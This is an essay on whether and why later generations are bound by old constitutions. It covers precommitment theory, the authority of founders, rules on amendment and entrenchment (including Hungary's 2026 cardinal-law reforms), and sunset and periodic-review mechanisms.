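Precommitment means restricting one's own later choices to guard against a foreseen lapse. In the standard example, from Homer, Ulysses wants to hear the sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he orders his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs for release. They refuse when he begs, and he survives. Spinoza applied the story to politics in the seventeenth century, in a passage that the political theorist Jon Elster quotes in *Ulysses Unbound* (2000). Spinoza describes kings who tell their judges to apply the law even against the king's own later commands, so a judge who refuses such a command is still obeying the king. On this view, a constitution is an order that a people gives its officials while it is calm, for them to follow when it is frightened or angry.

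In *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, the philosopher János Kis (2009) explains why the story of Ulysses is compatible with autonomy. Ulysses is lucid when he gives the order and foresees that he will not be later, so he has good reason to let the earlier decision prevail. His crew carry out a precise instruction and exercise no judgement of their own, so he remains in charge even while he is tied up. The man at the mast must also be the man who gave the order, a condition so obvious that it is easy to miss.

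Constitutions fail this last condition for everyone born after their adoption. Marmor describes the framers as a Ulysses who ties his political successors to the mast with him. Elster, who did much to popularise the comparison in *Ulysses and the Sirens*, conceded in his later *Ulysses Unbound* that constitutions often bind other people and need not be acts of self-binding. The people bound may be contemporaries, since a party that expects to lose power has reason to write its policies into a constitution first.

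Jeremy Waldron's *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998) raises objections that would hold even if the people who adopted a constitution never died. As Kis reports them, the main one is that a people is unlike a single weak-willed person because its members disagree in good faith. If 60 per cent of voters favour a rule in one decade and 45 per cent in another, opinion has shifted, but this does not show that the first majority was thinking clearly and the second was not. Judges are also unlike Ulysses's crew, because they must interpret abstract principles and so decide for themselves what they have been ordered to do. And if the danger is panic, which soon passes, a rule that delayed legislation would be enough.

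Stephen Holmes had already defended constitutional rules without relying on the analogy of Ulysses and the sirens. His essay *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* starts from Laurence Tribe's question of why a nation founded on consent would adopt an agreement "deliberately structured so as to be difficult to change". In Kis's summary, Holmes answers that individuals cannot act together until they have settled how to decide, and cannot decide anything if the procedure is always in dispute. Founders who fix the dates of elections and the powers of a legislature thus help their successors govern themselves, much as a shared grammar helps people talk.

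Waldron replied that this is not precommitment, because people who settle on a procedure are not trying to prevent any particular decision. Kis thinks this distinction is too sharp. Some procedures are more likely than others to produce correct decisions, so a people that entrenches the better one also prevents some bad decisions, and has reason to do so even if every citizen is always rational. He adds that Waldron's objections would count equally against elected legislatures, which Waldron supports. Representatives are a tiny minority of the people, they often disagree with most of their voters, and they too use their own judgement.

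Kis shows that entrenchment can make sense without any foreseen lapse, but his argument depends on the quality of the procedure, not on who chose it. A majority's choice does not improve a bad procedure. Waldron similarly argues that a democratic vote does not make an undemocratic policy democratic. González-Ricoy (2013) tries to answer him in *A Twofold Account of the Democratic Status of Constitutional Rights*, defending precommitment by adding conditions that a constitutional right must meet to count as democratic. Holmes's argument also shows only that a people needs some settled procedure, and a Senate elected by population would supply one too.

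Equal representation is a poor example of precommitment in any case, because the framers adopted it as a bargain, not to protect the people from a lapse they foresaw. The small states demanded it as a condition of union, and Madison, who had fought it at the convention, defended it in *The Federalist* as the lesser evil. A second chamber with seats distributed by population could also slow down hasty majorities. Kis's own account of self-government also requires the laws to treat citizens with equal concern and respect when they take part in collective decisions, which is hard to reconcile with a ratio of 68 to 1.

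Law & Liberty's *There's No Such Thing as a Constitutional Free Lunch* defends binding constitutions against the general dead-hand objection, arguing that a constitution that provides stability today must rest on past decisions. Its author accepts two narrower complaints as possible, that a constitution is too hard to amend or that its framers gained an undue advantage by being in the right place at the right time. Both complaints can be made against the Senate.

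Precommitment gives people a reason to wait before changing a constitutional rule that most of them reject, because a majority reacting to a bad year may later reconsider. If the majority has held the same view through five or six elections, it is no longer plausible that its judgment is only temporarily impaired.

### A people that outlives its members

In *Freedom and Time* (2001), Jed Rubenfeld drops the idea that the present majority is irrational and argues that self-government is different from doing what one wants at the moment. Someone who acted only on each day's wishes could never finish a long book or keep a difficult promise. Freedom over a lifetime includes making commitments and keeping them, sometimes when one would rather not. Rubenfeld holds that the same is true of a people, which he treats as an agent that exists across generations. On his view, the constitution is a commitment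 this people has made to itself, while a majority today expresses only what the people wants at present.

This view assumes that a nation is a single agent over centuries and that an agent's past commitment can outweigh its clear present judgement. States do persist in some respects. A treaty, for example, does not lapse when the officials who signed it die. Ackerman and Ronald Dworkin have defended related ideas, and David Strauss (2003), in *Common Law, Common Ground, and Jefferson's Principle*, counts Waldron among those who accept a community between generations. Waldron is also the best-known critic of the Ulysses story, so the idea of such a community does not depend on that story.

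Strauss himself objects that most Americans did not inherit the Constitution from their ancestors, because immigration and the widening of the vote mean that relatively few descend from anyone who took part in the great constitutional decisions. A new citizen may think of the framers as her own predecessors, as many do. But she may equally identify with another tradition or with none, and Strauss thinks a government has no business telling her otherwise. He concludes that the reason to obey must be one she could accept in either case.

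*Ulysses Rebound*, a thesis from York University in Canada, argues against the assumption behind many of these arguments that a real commitment must be self-imposed. Most people think they have some obligations they never chose, such as those to their parents. If a nation's commitments can also be unchosen, it matters less whether its citizens descend from the people who made them. But defenders of inherited commitments must then explain why Americans are bound by the Constitution but were not bound by their older allegiance to the British crown.

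The other premise is questionable even if a nation is one agent. A man who enters a monastery at twenty makes a serious commitment, and he would be treating it lightly if he left after one dull week. But if he no longer believes in God at forty, few people would say that staying makes him freer. A theory of commitment therefore has to distinguish breaking one's word from honestly changing one's mind. A nation cannot introspect to tell which it is doing, so the available evidence is how its living members vote, and the theory was supposed to explain why their vote is not decisive.

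It is also unclear which commitment Americans should keep in the case of the Senate. In *Reynolds v. Sims* (1964), the Supreme Court held that states must distribute the seats in both chambers of their own legislatures by population, because the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868, guarantees equal protection of the laws. It refused to treat the federal Senate as a precedent because the Senate came out of a compromise among states. A majority that wanted to change the Senate could say that it was keeping the nation's commitment to equality. Rubenfeld's theory gives a rule some claim on living people who reject it, but this claim weakens when the nation has since committed itself to a conflicting principle.

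### Settled, if not settled right

Strauss accepts Jefferson's premise for the sake of argument. Americans today, he writes, would not let even an exceptionally wise group in another country rule them, and the eighteenth century is further away in every relevant respect. He asks whether the living still have reason to follow what earlier generations wrote, even if they owe those generations nothing.

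Part of Strauss's answer is that today's majority often does not follow the constitutional text. Judges decide most disputes about free speech or discrimination by working from earlier cases, and the text plays little part. The people who ratified the Fourteenth Amendment thought racial segregation acceptable, but judges later read the amendment to forbid it. Strauss defends precedent on the grounds that it reflects trial and error no single judge could reproduce and that judges can revise it gradually, without appealing to the authority of ancestors. This gives the dead less power and judges more, so it answers the intergenerational difficulty but worsens Bickel's countermajoritarian difficulty.

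Americans do follow the Constitution where its text is precise, and Strauss explains this by its usefulness as common ground. Suppose one citizen would like presidents to serve for six years and another prefers four. Each values getting her own way at 3, getting the other's way at 2, and an unresolved quarrel at 0. Both prefer either term to a quarrel, but the payoffs don't determine which term to choose. Game theorists call this the "battle of the sexes", and they call an option that stands out to everyone a focal point. Four years is a focal point because everyone knows that the Constitution sets that term, so the two citizens can settle on it.

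Strauss argues that the reasons to obey the Constitution do not depend on the framers' authority. He compares it with Roman law, which medieval Europeans adopted because it was coherent, acceptable and readily available, although the Romans who wrote it had no claim to their obedience. He also argues that it is unfair for a citizen to rely on the text when she agrees with it and ignore it when she does not, because she takes advantage of people who put up with rules they dislike.

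Strauss acknowledges that Americans must put up with a malapportioned Senate in return for agreement on many other things. How good this trade is depends on the payoffs. In the example, the loser still gets 2, and over time different people will lose on different questions. With the Senate, however, residents of large states lose whenever the rule matters. If a Californian comes to value equal representation of the states at less than 0, because the Senate keeps blocking laws that she regards as matters of basic justice, the game gives her no reason to accept it. Strauss concedes that a text that forced truly unacceptable outcomes on people would be a poor focal point. He also concedes that where the reason for following a past decision is that it settles things, people should follow it only while unsettling it would do more harm than good.

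Marmor doubts that stability requires a written constitution, since New Zealand has none and England has had a stable regime for centuries. He also thinks stability matters far less for rights than for procedures, because people should have the rights they ought to have, not merely those they have had for a long time. This second objection does little to weaken Strauss's treatment of the Senate, because the Senate is a matter of procedure.

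A more serious weakness is that settlement gives people a reason to follow a rule but hardly any reason to keep it. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on a single day in September 1967. A driver who had switched alone the week before would have been dangerous, but once everyone had switched, the new rule settled matters as well as the old one had. Strauss's argument gives a majority that rejects equal representation a reason not to defy it, for instance by refusing to recognise laws that the Senate has passed. It gives that majority little reason to stop campaigning for a different Senate, since the disadvantages of change it identifies are mostly those of the transition. But small states can veto the change, so a majority that accepts the argument may end up obeying the rule indefinitely.

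### What the living accept

Joseph Raz argued in a 1998 essay that the authority of a constitution's makers may explain why people should obey it when it is new, but not when it is old. He thought an old constitution is valid because people now practise it. Marmor quotes him as saying that a country's constitution is legitimate because "it is the constitution it has", provided it stays within the limits set by moral principles. Many different constitutions would fall within those limits, and Raz thought a country needs no further reason to follow its own.

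Marmor accepts this argument as applied to rules about offices and lawmaking, but he adds that a practice's existence is never the whole reason to follow it. The practice must also do something valuable, such as solve a problem that people would otherwise face. He rejects the argument as applied to bills of rights. Whether one generation may fix the meaning of contested rights for another is a moral question, and anyone who assumes that doing so is within the moral limits has assumed the answer.

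Equal representation of the states in the Senate probably lies within Raz's limits. Australia gives each of its states the same number of senators, and Switzerland gives most of its cantons two seats each in its upper house. Germany compromises by giving its states between three and six votes according to size. Few people think the Australian and Swiss systems are so unjust that citizens may ignore them. An American who wants seats distributed by population can therefore still hold that Wyoming's senators are lawfully in office, because she accepts the constitution as a whole even though she rejects this rule. But if Americans adopted a reformed Senate, Raz's argument would support it just as well the next day.

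A theory that bases a constitution's authority on present acceptance must also say whose acceptance counts. Judges and officials can keep a practice going while much of the public objects, so such a theory may justify less than it appears to. Judges can also enforce recent beliefs while claiming to follow old ones. *Heller & Originalism's Dead Hand* examines the Supreme Court's 2008 ruling in *District of Columbia v. Heller*, which recognised an individual right to keep a handgun at home. The Court's majority claimed to follow what eighteenth-century Americans had decided, but the article finds signs in the opinion that it enforced the beliefs of people who lived long after ratification. If so, the dead had less influence than the judges claimed, though the living people whose convictions prevailed need not have been a majority of the public.

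One might instead argue that people should obey a constitution because its rules are good, whether or not they accept them. The dead then have no authority, and their rules bind only as any good rule would. This view gives the clearest verdict on a rule the majority rejects, because only the rule's justice matters, not its age or unpopularity. But people who disagree about the Senate disagree about whether it is just, so they cannot use this argument to decide what to do until they have settled that dispute.

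Adam Samaha's *Dead Hand Arguments and Constitutional Interpretation* (2008) argues that the reason for obeying a constitution shows much less about how judges should read it than many lawyers expect. A theory of authority can identify which text counts as law, but it seldom dictates a method of interpretation, and Samaha suspects that the more persuasive such theories are, the less they imply about method. Strauss's common ground may be an example, since it appeals to people with very different views of the framers because it requires so little of them. Strauss nevertheless draws conclusions about method from it. He thinks that making vague clauses specific by tying them to their ratifiers' beliefs would produce results that people could not accept.

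Samaha does think theories of authority can help weigh one source of law against another when both bear on the same decision. In 1962, for example, Colorado's voters approved a state senate whose seats were not apportioned by population, by 305,700 to 172,725 and with a majority in every county. Two years later, on the same day as *Reynolds*, the Supreme Court struck the plan down under the equal protection clause, ratified in 1868. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that the people who ratified the Fourteenth Amendment had not understood it to govern the distribution of seats. If law gets its authority from present acceptance, the 1962 vote was a very strong source. If a rule's authority depends on its merit, the size and date of the majority did not matter, and the Court had only to ask whether Denver's voters deserved an equal say.

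## How hard a constitution should be to change

A citizen may accept that she should obey an old constitution and still want to change it. How many people she has to persuade depends on its amendment rules, which its framers also wrote. Theorists call a constitution rigid when it is very hard to amend.

### Supermajorities, extra approvals, delays and eternity clauses

A supermajority requirement, such as two-thirds, lets 40 per cent of a parliament keep a rule that the other 60 per cent oppose. Some countries also require approval from more than one body. An Australian amendment needs a majority of all voters and majorities in at least four of the six states, and Australians have passed only 8 of the 45 amendments that governments have put to them. Other countries require a delay. Sweden's parliament can amend the constitution by simple majority, but it must vote twice, with a general election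 in between. An eternity clause forbids any majority, however large, from amending the clause itself or other named provisions.

Delays and supermajority rules burden later people differently. A delay tests whether a majority will last, and a majority that does gets its way. A delay is therefore enough to guard against panic, as Waldron argued in criticizing the Ulysses analogy. Under a supermajority rule, a minority can keep blocking change for as long as it holds together.

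### Thirteen states

Article V of the United States Constitution requires both supermajorities and approval by the states. Two-thirds of each house of Congress can propose an amendment, or two-thirds of the state legislatures can ask Congress to call a convention to propose one. Three-quarters of the states, now 38 of 50, must then ratify it, so 13 states can block any amendment. At the 2020 census the 13 least populous states had 14.6 million inhabitants, or 4.4 per cent of the fifty states' 330.8 million. The 38 least populous states have about 40 per cent of the population, so in theory they could ratify an amendment that most Americans opposed.

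The figure of 4.4 per cent is a lower limit. Real opposition rarely comes from all the smallest states at once, because voters in Vermont and Hawaii seldom agree with those in Wyoming and Idaho. In 1972 Congress proposed the Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex. When its extended deadline passed in 1982, 35 states had voted to ratify it, and the other 15 contained nearly 30 per cent of Americans. The states took only about a hundred days in 1971 to ratify the amendment that lowered the voting age to 18. Under Article V, a change with support in every region can pass quickly, but opponents concentrated in enough states can block one that a clear national majority wants.

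### Parliaments that cannot bind each other

British constitutional doctrine holds that no Parliament can bind its successors. The Act of Union of 1800 joined the established churches of England and Ireland and declared the arrangement permanent, and in 1869 Parliament ended it with an ordinary Act. In 2011 Parliament required a vote of two-thirds of MPs to call an early election. Three times in 2019, Boris Johnson's government failed to get that many votes, so it asked Parliament to set the date in a separate Act, which needed only a simple majority.

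In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of power that an all-powerful parliament could have. If its power is continuing, every parliament is equally free, and none can limit the next. If its power is self-embracing, it can limit itself and so leave later parliaments with less power than it had. Hart thought logic did not settle which kind a country's parliament has, and that British courts had accepted continuing power. Continuing power treats generations equally, since each may decide anything except to bind its successors.

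A constitution that can be changed by ordinary legislation gives later people no legal protection against a bare majority that abuses its position. The British Parliament postponed general elections by ordinary Acts in both world wars, and voters who had elected MPs in 1935 did not get another general election until 1945. Few people thought this an abuse in wartime, but an abusive postponement would also have required only an ordinary Act.

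### The founders' easier path

Critics of rigid constitutions object that founders often adopt their rules by an easier procedure than the one they leave to their successors. The Articles of Confederation, the first American constitution, required every state legislature to approve any change. The delegates of 1787 set this requirement aside and provided that their Constitution would take effect once conventions in nine of the thirteen states ratified it. A simple majority in each convention was enough, and New York's ratified by 30 votes to 27.

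The asymmetry in this case is smaller than critics sometimes suggest. Ratification required nine of the thirteen states, or 69 per cent, and Article V would have required ten. The gap is wider at the proposal stage, where the convention decided by a simple majority of state delegations and Congress now needs two-thirds of each house. In West Germany the asymmetry was much greater. In May 1949 a council of 65 members chosen by the state parliaments adopted the Basic Law by 53 votes to 12. All but one of the state parliaments approved it, and there was no referendum. The council had placed several principles beyond amendment, so even a unanimous German parliament could not lawfully abolish them today.

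One remedy is to require founders to adopt a rule by at least as large a majority as they set for repealing it. The American law professors John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport call this symmetric entrenchment. It is fair among people who could all have voted, but it does little for anyone born later. Suppose 70 per cent of voters adopt a rule that needs two-thirds to repeal, and fifty years later 60 per cent oppose it. The rule survives because its supporters voted first, though most of them are now dead. Later generations can entrench rules, but they also need a supermajority, and any rule that conflicts with the founders' must replace it.

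In *Whose Constitution?*, Tremmel (2019) considers both people's sovereignty and the welfare they forgo under a lasting constitution, and concludes that very rigid constitutions are incompatible with intergenerational justice. That conclusion leaves room for moderate rigidity if later generations gain something from it.

### Protecting children from their parents

In *Constitutions and Future Generations*, an early essay, Gosseries observed that devices that better guarantee future people's rights also restrict those people's sovereignty. In *The intergenerational case for constitutional rigidity* (2014), he argues that rigidity between generations can still have an intergenerational justification. He distinguishes it from rigidity within a generation, which restrains people who are all there to vote on the rule.

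A claim that the founders still have authority cannot easily justify making a constitution hard to change. In *Sovereignty across living generations*, Gosseries (2025) opposes Ferrara's view that a constitution's democratic legitimacy depends on the whole sequence of generations, and defends a "serial" view that considers each generation separately. He also argues that worries about each generation overturning the regime can be answered on grounds other than democratic legitimacy. On this approach, rigidity has to be justified by its benefits to the people who later live under it.

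A constitution that is hard to change may let grandparents protect their grandchildren from the generation in between. Suppose that grandparents cap public borrowing, and that parents want to repeal the cap, spend the money and leave the debt to children who are too young to vote. If repeal needs only a simple majority, the parents will probably succeed. If it needs two-thirds, they must also persuade people who have doubts. When the children grow up, the cap will restrain them too, in favour of the next generation.

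In 2009 Germany's parliament amended the constitution to cap the federal government's structural deficit, the part that does not come from a weak economy, at 0.35 per cent of national income. It delayed the cap's full application to the federal government until 2016 and to the states until 2020. In March 2025, after an election but before the new Bundestag (the lower house) met, the outgoing one loosened the cap to allow borrowing for defence and infrastructure. The parties that supported the change would have been seven seats short of the required two-thirds majority in the new Bundestag. This requirement made the change harder but did not prevent it. It is unclear whether the change wronged the young, who will use the infrastructure. On Madison's view, that depends on how much of the borrowing goes to things that benefit them.

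The argument also assumes that the grandparents are fairer than the parents. They may be, because people often judge a dispute more impartially when they have nothing to gain from it. But people may not think hard about whether a rule is reasonable when it mainly burdens their successors and asks little of them. Rigidity preserves whatever the constitution contains, including rules that let the old take advantage of the young. It protects children from their parents only if an earlier generation wrote a rule in the children's favour that the parents would otherwise break.

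A constitution that is hard to amend protects more dependably against new entrenchment, because parents cannot easily write their own preferences into it, where their children would struggle to remove them. This protection requires a demanding amendment procedure, but the constitution need not contain many policies.

### Rules that nobody may amend

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg argues in *Democracy and Legal Change* (2007) that changing the law is a fundamental and attractive democratic activity, and that legislators have typically made laws unamendable for strategic or even unjust purposes. Article V of the US Constitution, for example, prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. She also argues that the law can still change under an unamendable clause, but the power to change it moves from legislators to courts, because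 judges still decide what the clause means.

An amendment that Congress proposed in 1861 supports her reading of the history. Congress hoped it would keep more southern states from leaving the Union. According to the National Archives' *Unratified Amendments* (2020), Representative Thomas Corwin of Ohio introduced the text on 26 February. It would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress the power to abolish or interfere with a state's "domestic institutions", including slavery. Both houses approved it within a week, and Abraham Lincoln said in his inaugural address that he had no objection to making such a guarantee "express and irrevocable". According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, eleven southern states seceded before the states could ratify it, and in 1865 the states instead ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery.

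The Corwin Amendment would have prohibited amendments giving Congress power over slavery, but it did not prohibit its own repeal, so opponents of slavery could have repealed it first and then passed an abolition amendment. Article V was the larger obstacle because it requires three-quarters of the states to ratify an amendment. If the fifteen states that allowed slavery in 1861 had all kept refusing, ratification would have required a Union of at least sixty states, and there are fifty today. Supporters of abolition reached the threshold in 1865 because the Union had won the war. Eight of the 27 states that ratified were former Confederate states under new governments.

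Article 79(3) of the German Basic Law is a better case for unamendable rules. It forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in legislation, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity, democracy and the rule of law. Its drafters remembered March 1933, when the Reichstag voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The government had arrested or driven off the Communist deputies, and the constitution then allowed a two-thirds majority to change anything. A clause like Article 79(3) would have made it harder to present the vote as lawful, which mattered because judges and officials treated the result as law. It could not have protected deputies from the stormtroopers in the building.

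Schwartzberg's point about judges applies even here. In 2009 Germany's Constitutional Court considered the Lisbon Treaty, which expanded the powers of the European Union. It held that only the German people, not parliament, could take the country into a European federal state, and that they would have to adopt a new constitution to do so. Article 146 allows the people to replace the Basic Law by a free decision, so the eternity clause restrains their representatives more clearly than the people themselves. Parliament has amended other parts of the Basic Law more than sixty times.

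### Hungary's cardinal laws

Hungary's parliament can pass most laws by simple majority, but cardinal laws need the votes of two-thirds of the members present. According to Beáta Bakó's *The Big Lie of Two Thirds Majority* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), such laws date from the transition to democracy and were meant to make parties compromise on matters such as courts, elections and citizenship. After Viktor Orbán's party Fidesz won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, it added matters of ordinary policy, including pensions, asylum and some taxes. Gizińska counts about 35 areas in *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (2026). Bakó writes that Fidesz expected a later government with a simple majority to be unable to change these policies.

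A constitution that is hard to change may not protect the young when it comes to pensions. Workers pay for the pensions of the old, so entrenching the pension rules makes it harder for a later majority of workers to renegotiate them.

In April 2026 Tisza, a new party led by Péter Magyar, won 141 of the 199 seats with 53 per cent of the vote, as ConstitutionNet's *Out of Illiberal Christian Democracy* (2026) reports. Fidesz had rewritten the electoral law to favour the strongest party, which was now Tisza. A strictly proportional system would have given Tisza about 106 seats, a majority but well short of the 133 needed to amend the constitution, and the cardinal laws would have bound the new government as Fidesz intended.

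Hungary's parliament adopted the seventeenth amendment to the constitution on 13 July. CMS's *Hungary’s parliament passes amendment of the constitution* (2026) reports that it allows ordinary laws to govern the fundamental rules of the pension system, some operations of the central bank and the State Audit Office, and the institutions for freedom of information. The government had also proposed removing farmland and state property from the list of matters that require cardinal laws, but a parliamentary committee kept both on it, according to Origo's *Alaptörvény* (2026). Farmland, the protection of families and the suspension of citizenship still require cardinal laws, according to the Ministry of Justice's official translation, *The Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026).

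The government's stated reason for the change was that the majority of the day should be able to govern while basic constitutional guarantees remain (quoted in Infostart, *Megjelent a szöveg*, 2026). Tisza gained little because it already had a two-thirds majority. The change will mainly benefit later governments with ordinary majorities, possibly including one led by Fidesz.

The amendment also limits later voters by barring anyone who has served twelve years in parliament from standing again. Gizińska says this excludes 22 of Fidesz's 52 MPs. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights group, support the aim of restoring the rule of law. But they object that the public had only five days to comment and that the limit on MPs mostly affects the opposition. They would have left the limit,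 and the reduction in two-thirds laws, to the process of writing a new constitution.

That process has begun slowly. In October Magyar described a supervisory body above party politics, whose members universities and the president might help choose, as Világgazdaság's *Magyar Péter bejelentette* (2026) reports. On 2 December he announced that a bill setting out the procedure would probably go to public discussion that week, according to *Hungarian Government Launching Process to Develop New Constitution* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. He had promised a new constitution and a new electoral law by 2030.

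Bakó thinks two-thirds of parliament is too low a threshold for constitutional change, since one party can reach it alone. Fidesz amended its own constitution fifteen times. She would abolish most cardinal laws but keep special protection for the Constitutional Court, elections and the powers of local government. She wants electoral laws to be approved by referendum instead of by a higher threshold in parliament. Hungary's earlier constitution required four-fifths of MPs to agree on how to prepare a new one, but two-thirds could repeal that requirement, and Fidesz did so in 2010.

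### Protecting a choice and protecting a policy

Bakó's list contains mostly rules about who decides, while Fidesz's additions were mostly decisions. If Hungarians entrench free elections and later dislike their pensions, they can elect a government that will change them, unless the pension formula is entrenched too. Entrenching elections closes one choice to keep many others open, an idea that recent writers have developed into what they call the lock-in paradox.

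Distinguishing procedure from policy is not enough, however, because procedures can also favour one side, as with Fidesz's electoral law and the equal representation of American states in the Senate. A better test is whether people who lose under a rule still have a fair chance of winning later under the same rule. Free speech and secret ballots pass, even though they limit what a majority may do. A system that gives the largest party a far larger share of seats than of votes does worse, though Tisza's victory shows that a party can use such a system against the people who designed it.

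It also matters who holds the power to choose that a rule protects. Corwin's text left slavery to each state, so its supporters could describe it as a defence of self-government. But enslaved people, whom it affected most, had no vote in those states, and their children would have inherited both their enslavement and their lack of a vote. A clause that protects a majority's power to oppress other people takes away far more choices than it provides.

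Most of Article 79(3) passes this test, because dignity, democracy and the rule of law help people to contest later decisions. Its protection of the federal states is harder to defend. The drafters had reason to fear central power after the Nazis abolished the state parliaments in 1934, and the Western Allies insisted on a federal system in 1948. But Swedes live in a unitary state and choose their governments as freely as Germans do. If most Germans came to prefer a unitary state, the clause would prevent them from creating one by amendment, without obviously making their freedom to choose their governments any safer.

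## Sunset clauses and compulsory periodic review

A rule that few people still like can last for decades because nobody with the power to propose its repeal does so. Legislators can guard against this in two ways. A sunset clause makes a law lapse unless they renew it. Compulsory periodic review obliges officials to ask at fixed intervals whether a law or constitution should change, but leaves it in force if the answer is no. Jefferson proposed in 1789 that all laws expire, and in 1816 he proposed something close to periodic review for Virginia's constitution. Governments have since tried both methods.

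### Who has to win

Suppose a law needs the approval of a lower house, an upper house and a president, and that some years later each of the three either favours or opposes it, which gives eight combinations. If all three favour the law, it stays in force with or without a sunset clause, and if all three oppose it, it ends either way. In the other six cases no bill can pass, so a law without an end date stays in force because its opponents cannot repeal it, while a law with a sunset clause lapses because its supporters cannot renew it. The law without an end date therefore survives in seven of the eight cases, and the law with a sunset clause in one.

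The gap widens as more bodies gain the power to block a bill, and it disappears when a single chamber decides by simple majority. In that chamber, the members who could renew a law could also have defeated a repeal, so a sunset clause only forces them to vote. Expiry also creates bargaining power where several bodies can block a bill. A senator who mildly favours a law can threaten to let it lapse unless she gets something in return.

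Under periodic review, a law still stays in force unless it is repealed. Review helps the law's opponents when a committee chair or party leader refuses to schedule a vote, but not when they would lose the vote in one of the chambers.

The American ban on assault weapons shows how a sunset clause makes expiry the default. In 1994 Congress banned the manufacture and sale of many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. By 2004 President George W. Bush had said he would sign a renewal, and polls put public support at about two-thirds. The Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach a renewal to another bill, but then rejected the whole bill. House leaders never held a vote, and the ban lapsed that September. Without an end date, the ban would have stayed in force unless its opponents got a repeal through that same Senate.

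### Laws that expire

Colorado passed the first general sunset law in 1976, at the urging of the citizens' lobby Common Cause. The law set end dates for state regulatory boards and required a review of each board before its date. Within about five years, 35 other states had similar laws. Common Cause reported in 1982 that legislatures had terminated roughly a fifth of the bodies they had reviewed. That figure is hard to interpret, because legislatures also abolish agencies without sunset laws, and many of the terminated bodies were small. Colorado's first round abolished only a few minor boards, and contemporaries estimated that the reviews had cost far more than the closures saved. When the political scientist Richard Kearney surveyed the states in 1990, about a dozen had repealed or suspended their laws, often because the reviews took a lot of staff time and achieved little.

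Congress has repeatedly renewed some temporary laws. Section 5 of the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required states and counties with a record of racial discrimination in voting to get federal approval before they changed their election rules. Congress first enacted it for five years and renewed it in 1970, 1975, 1982 and 2006. The 2006 renewal was for 25 years and passed by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate, but it kept the old formula for deciding which places the section covered, which relied on voting data from 1972 and earlier. In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013) the Supreme Court struck down the formula by five votes to four because it no longer reflected current conditions. The dissenting justices replied that Congress had compiled a record of more than 15,000 pages. Members had studied the subject, but a new formula would have required them to agree on which states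 to add and which to release, and renewing the old one let them avoid that argument.

### Canada's five-year limit

Section 33 of Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms, known as the notwithstanding clause, lets Parliament or a provincial legislature keep a law in force even if it violates certain Charter rights. Each use lapses after five years, although the legislature may renew it as often as it likes. Five years is also the longest a legislature may normally sit, so voters get an election before each renewal.

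Quebec has used the clause most, with mixed results. In 1982 its legislature, which had not agreed to the Charter, attached the override to every existing provincial law in a single act. In 1988 it invoked the clause to keep a rule requiring French-only outdoor signs after the Supreme Court ruled against the policy. When that five-year override was about to expire in 1993, the government changed the law to allow other languages on signs as long as French predominated. A United Nations committee had also criticised the rule that year, so the deadline does not fully explain the change, but it forced the government to decide.

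By contrast, Quebec has kept the override in place for its secularism law, Bill 21, which forbids teachers, police officers and other officials in positions of authority to wear religious symbols at work. According to Torys' *Notwithstanding, But Not Without Scrutiny* (2026), a law firm's summary, Quebec invoked the clause when it passed the law in 2019 and renewed it in 2024, so the next decision falls in 2029. The Supreme Court upheld most of the law on 27 November 2026. Four of its seven judges held that courts may still declare that a law infringes rights while the override protects it. Such a declaration could inform voters before a renewal, but a different majority of four declined to make one in this case.

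Quebec's legislature has one chamber and decides by simple majority, so the expiry of an override barely changes who has to win and mainly guarantees that the question comes up again. CityNews' *Supreme Court of Canada upholds most of Quebec’s secularism law* (2026) reports that Joe Ortona, who chairs the English Montreal School Board and helped lead the challenge, said after the ruling that lobbying would continue until the 2029 renewal. He also pointed out that the province now has a minority government. In CityNews' *Quebec’s Bill 21 lands in the Supreme Court* (2026), the law professor Louis-Philippe Lampron objects that nobody can simply tell a minority to rely on the ballot box. His objection points to a limit of every sunset clause, because expiry protects today's majority from an earlier one but gives a Muslim teacher in a headscarf little protection from a majority that still wants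 the law.

### Fourteen states that must ask

Fourteen American state constitutions require a regular popular vote on whether to call a constitutional convention. Alaska, Hawaii, Iowa, New Hampshire and Rhode Island hold the vote roughly every ten years, Michigan every sixteen, and Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Missouri, Montana, New York, Ohio and Oklahoma every twenty. According to the State Constitutional Convention Clearinghouse, a website that tracks these votes, the purpose is to let the people bypass the legislature's control over which amendments reach the ballot.

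Voters nearly always reject a constitutional convention. In Missouri, 63.7 per cent voted against one in 1962, 69.5 per cent in 1982 and 65.5 per cent in 2002, according to Ballotpedia's *Missouri Constitutional Convention Question (2022)*, and voters there rejected another in 2022. New York's voters refused in 2017 and Alaska's in 2022. The last convention met in Rhode Island in 1986, two years after voters approved it, and put 14 amendments on the ballot, according to Ballotpedia's *Constitutional convention referral*.

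A majority for a convention has not always led to one. In 1970 Alaskans voted yes by 34,911 to 34,472, but the state's supreme court threw out the result because the ballot wording had implied that the constitution required a convention. Asked again in 1972, they voted no by almost two to one. In Hawaii in 1996 and Maryland in 2010, more people voted yes than no, but officials counted blank answers as no votes. The periodic vote is meant to bypass the legislature, but in two states it failed because it needed the legislature's cooperation. Iowa's legislature ignored a yes vote in the early 1920s, and Oklahoma's has refused to put the question to voters since 1970, according to the Clearinghouse's *Periodic Constitutional Convention Comparative Information*.

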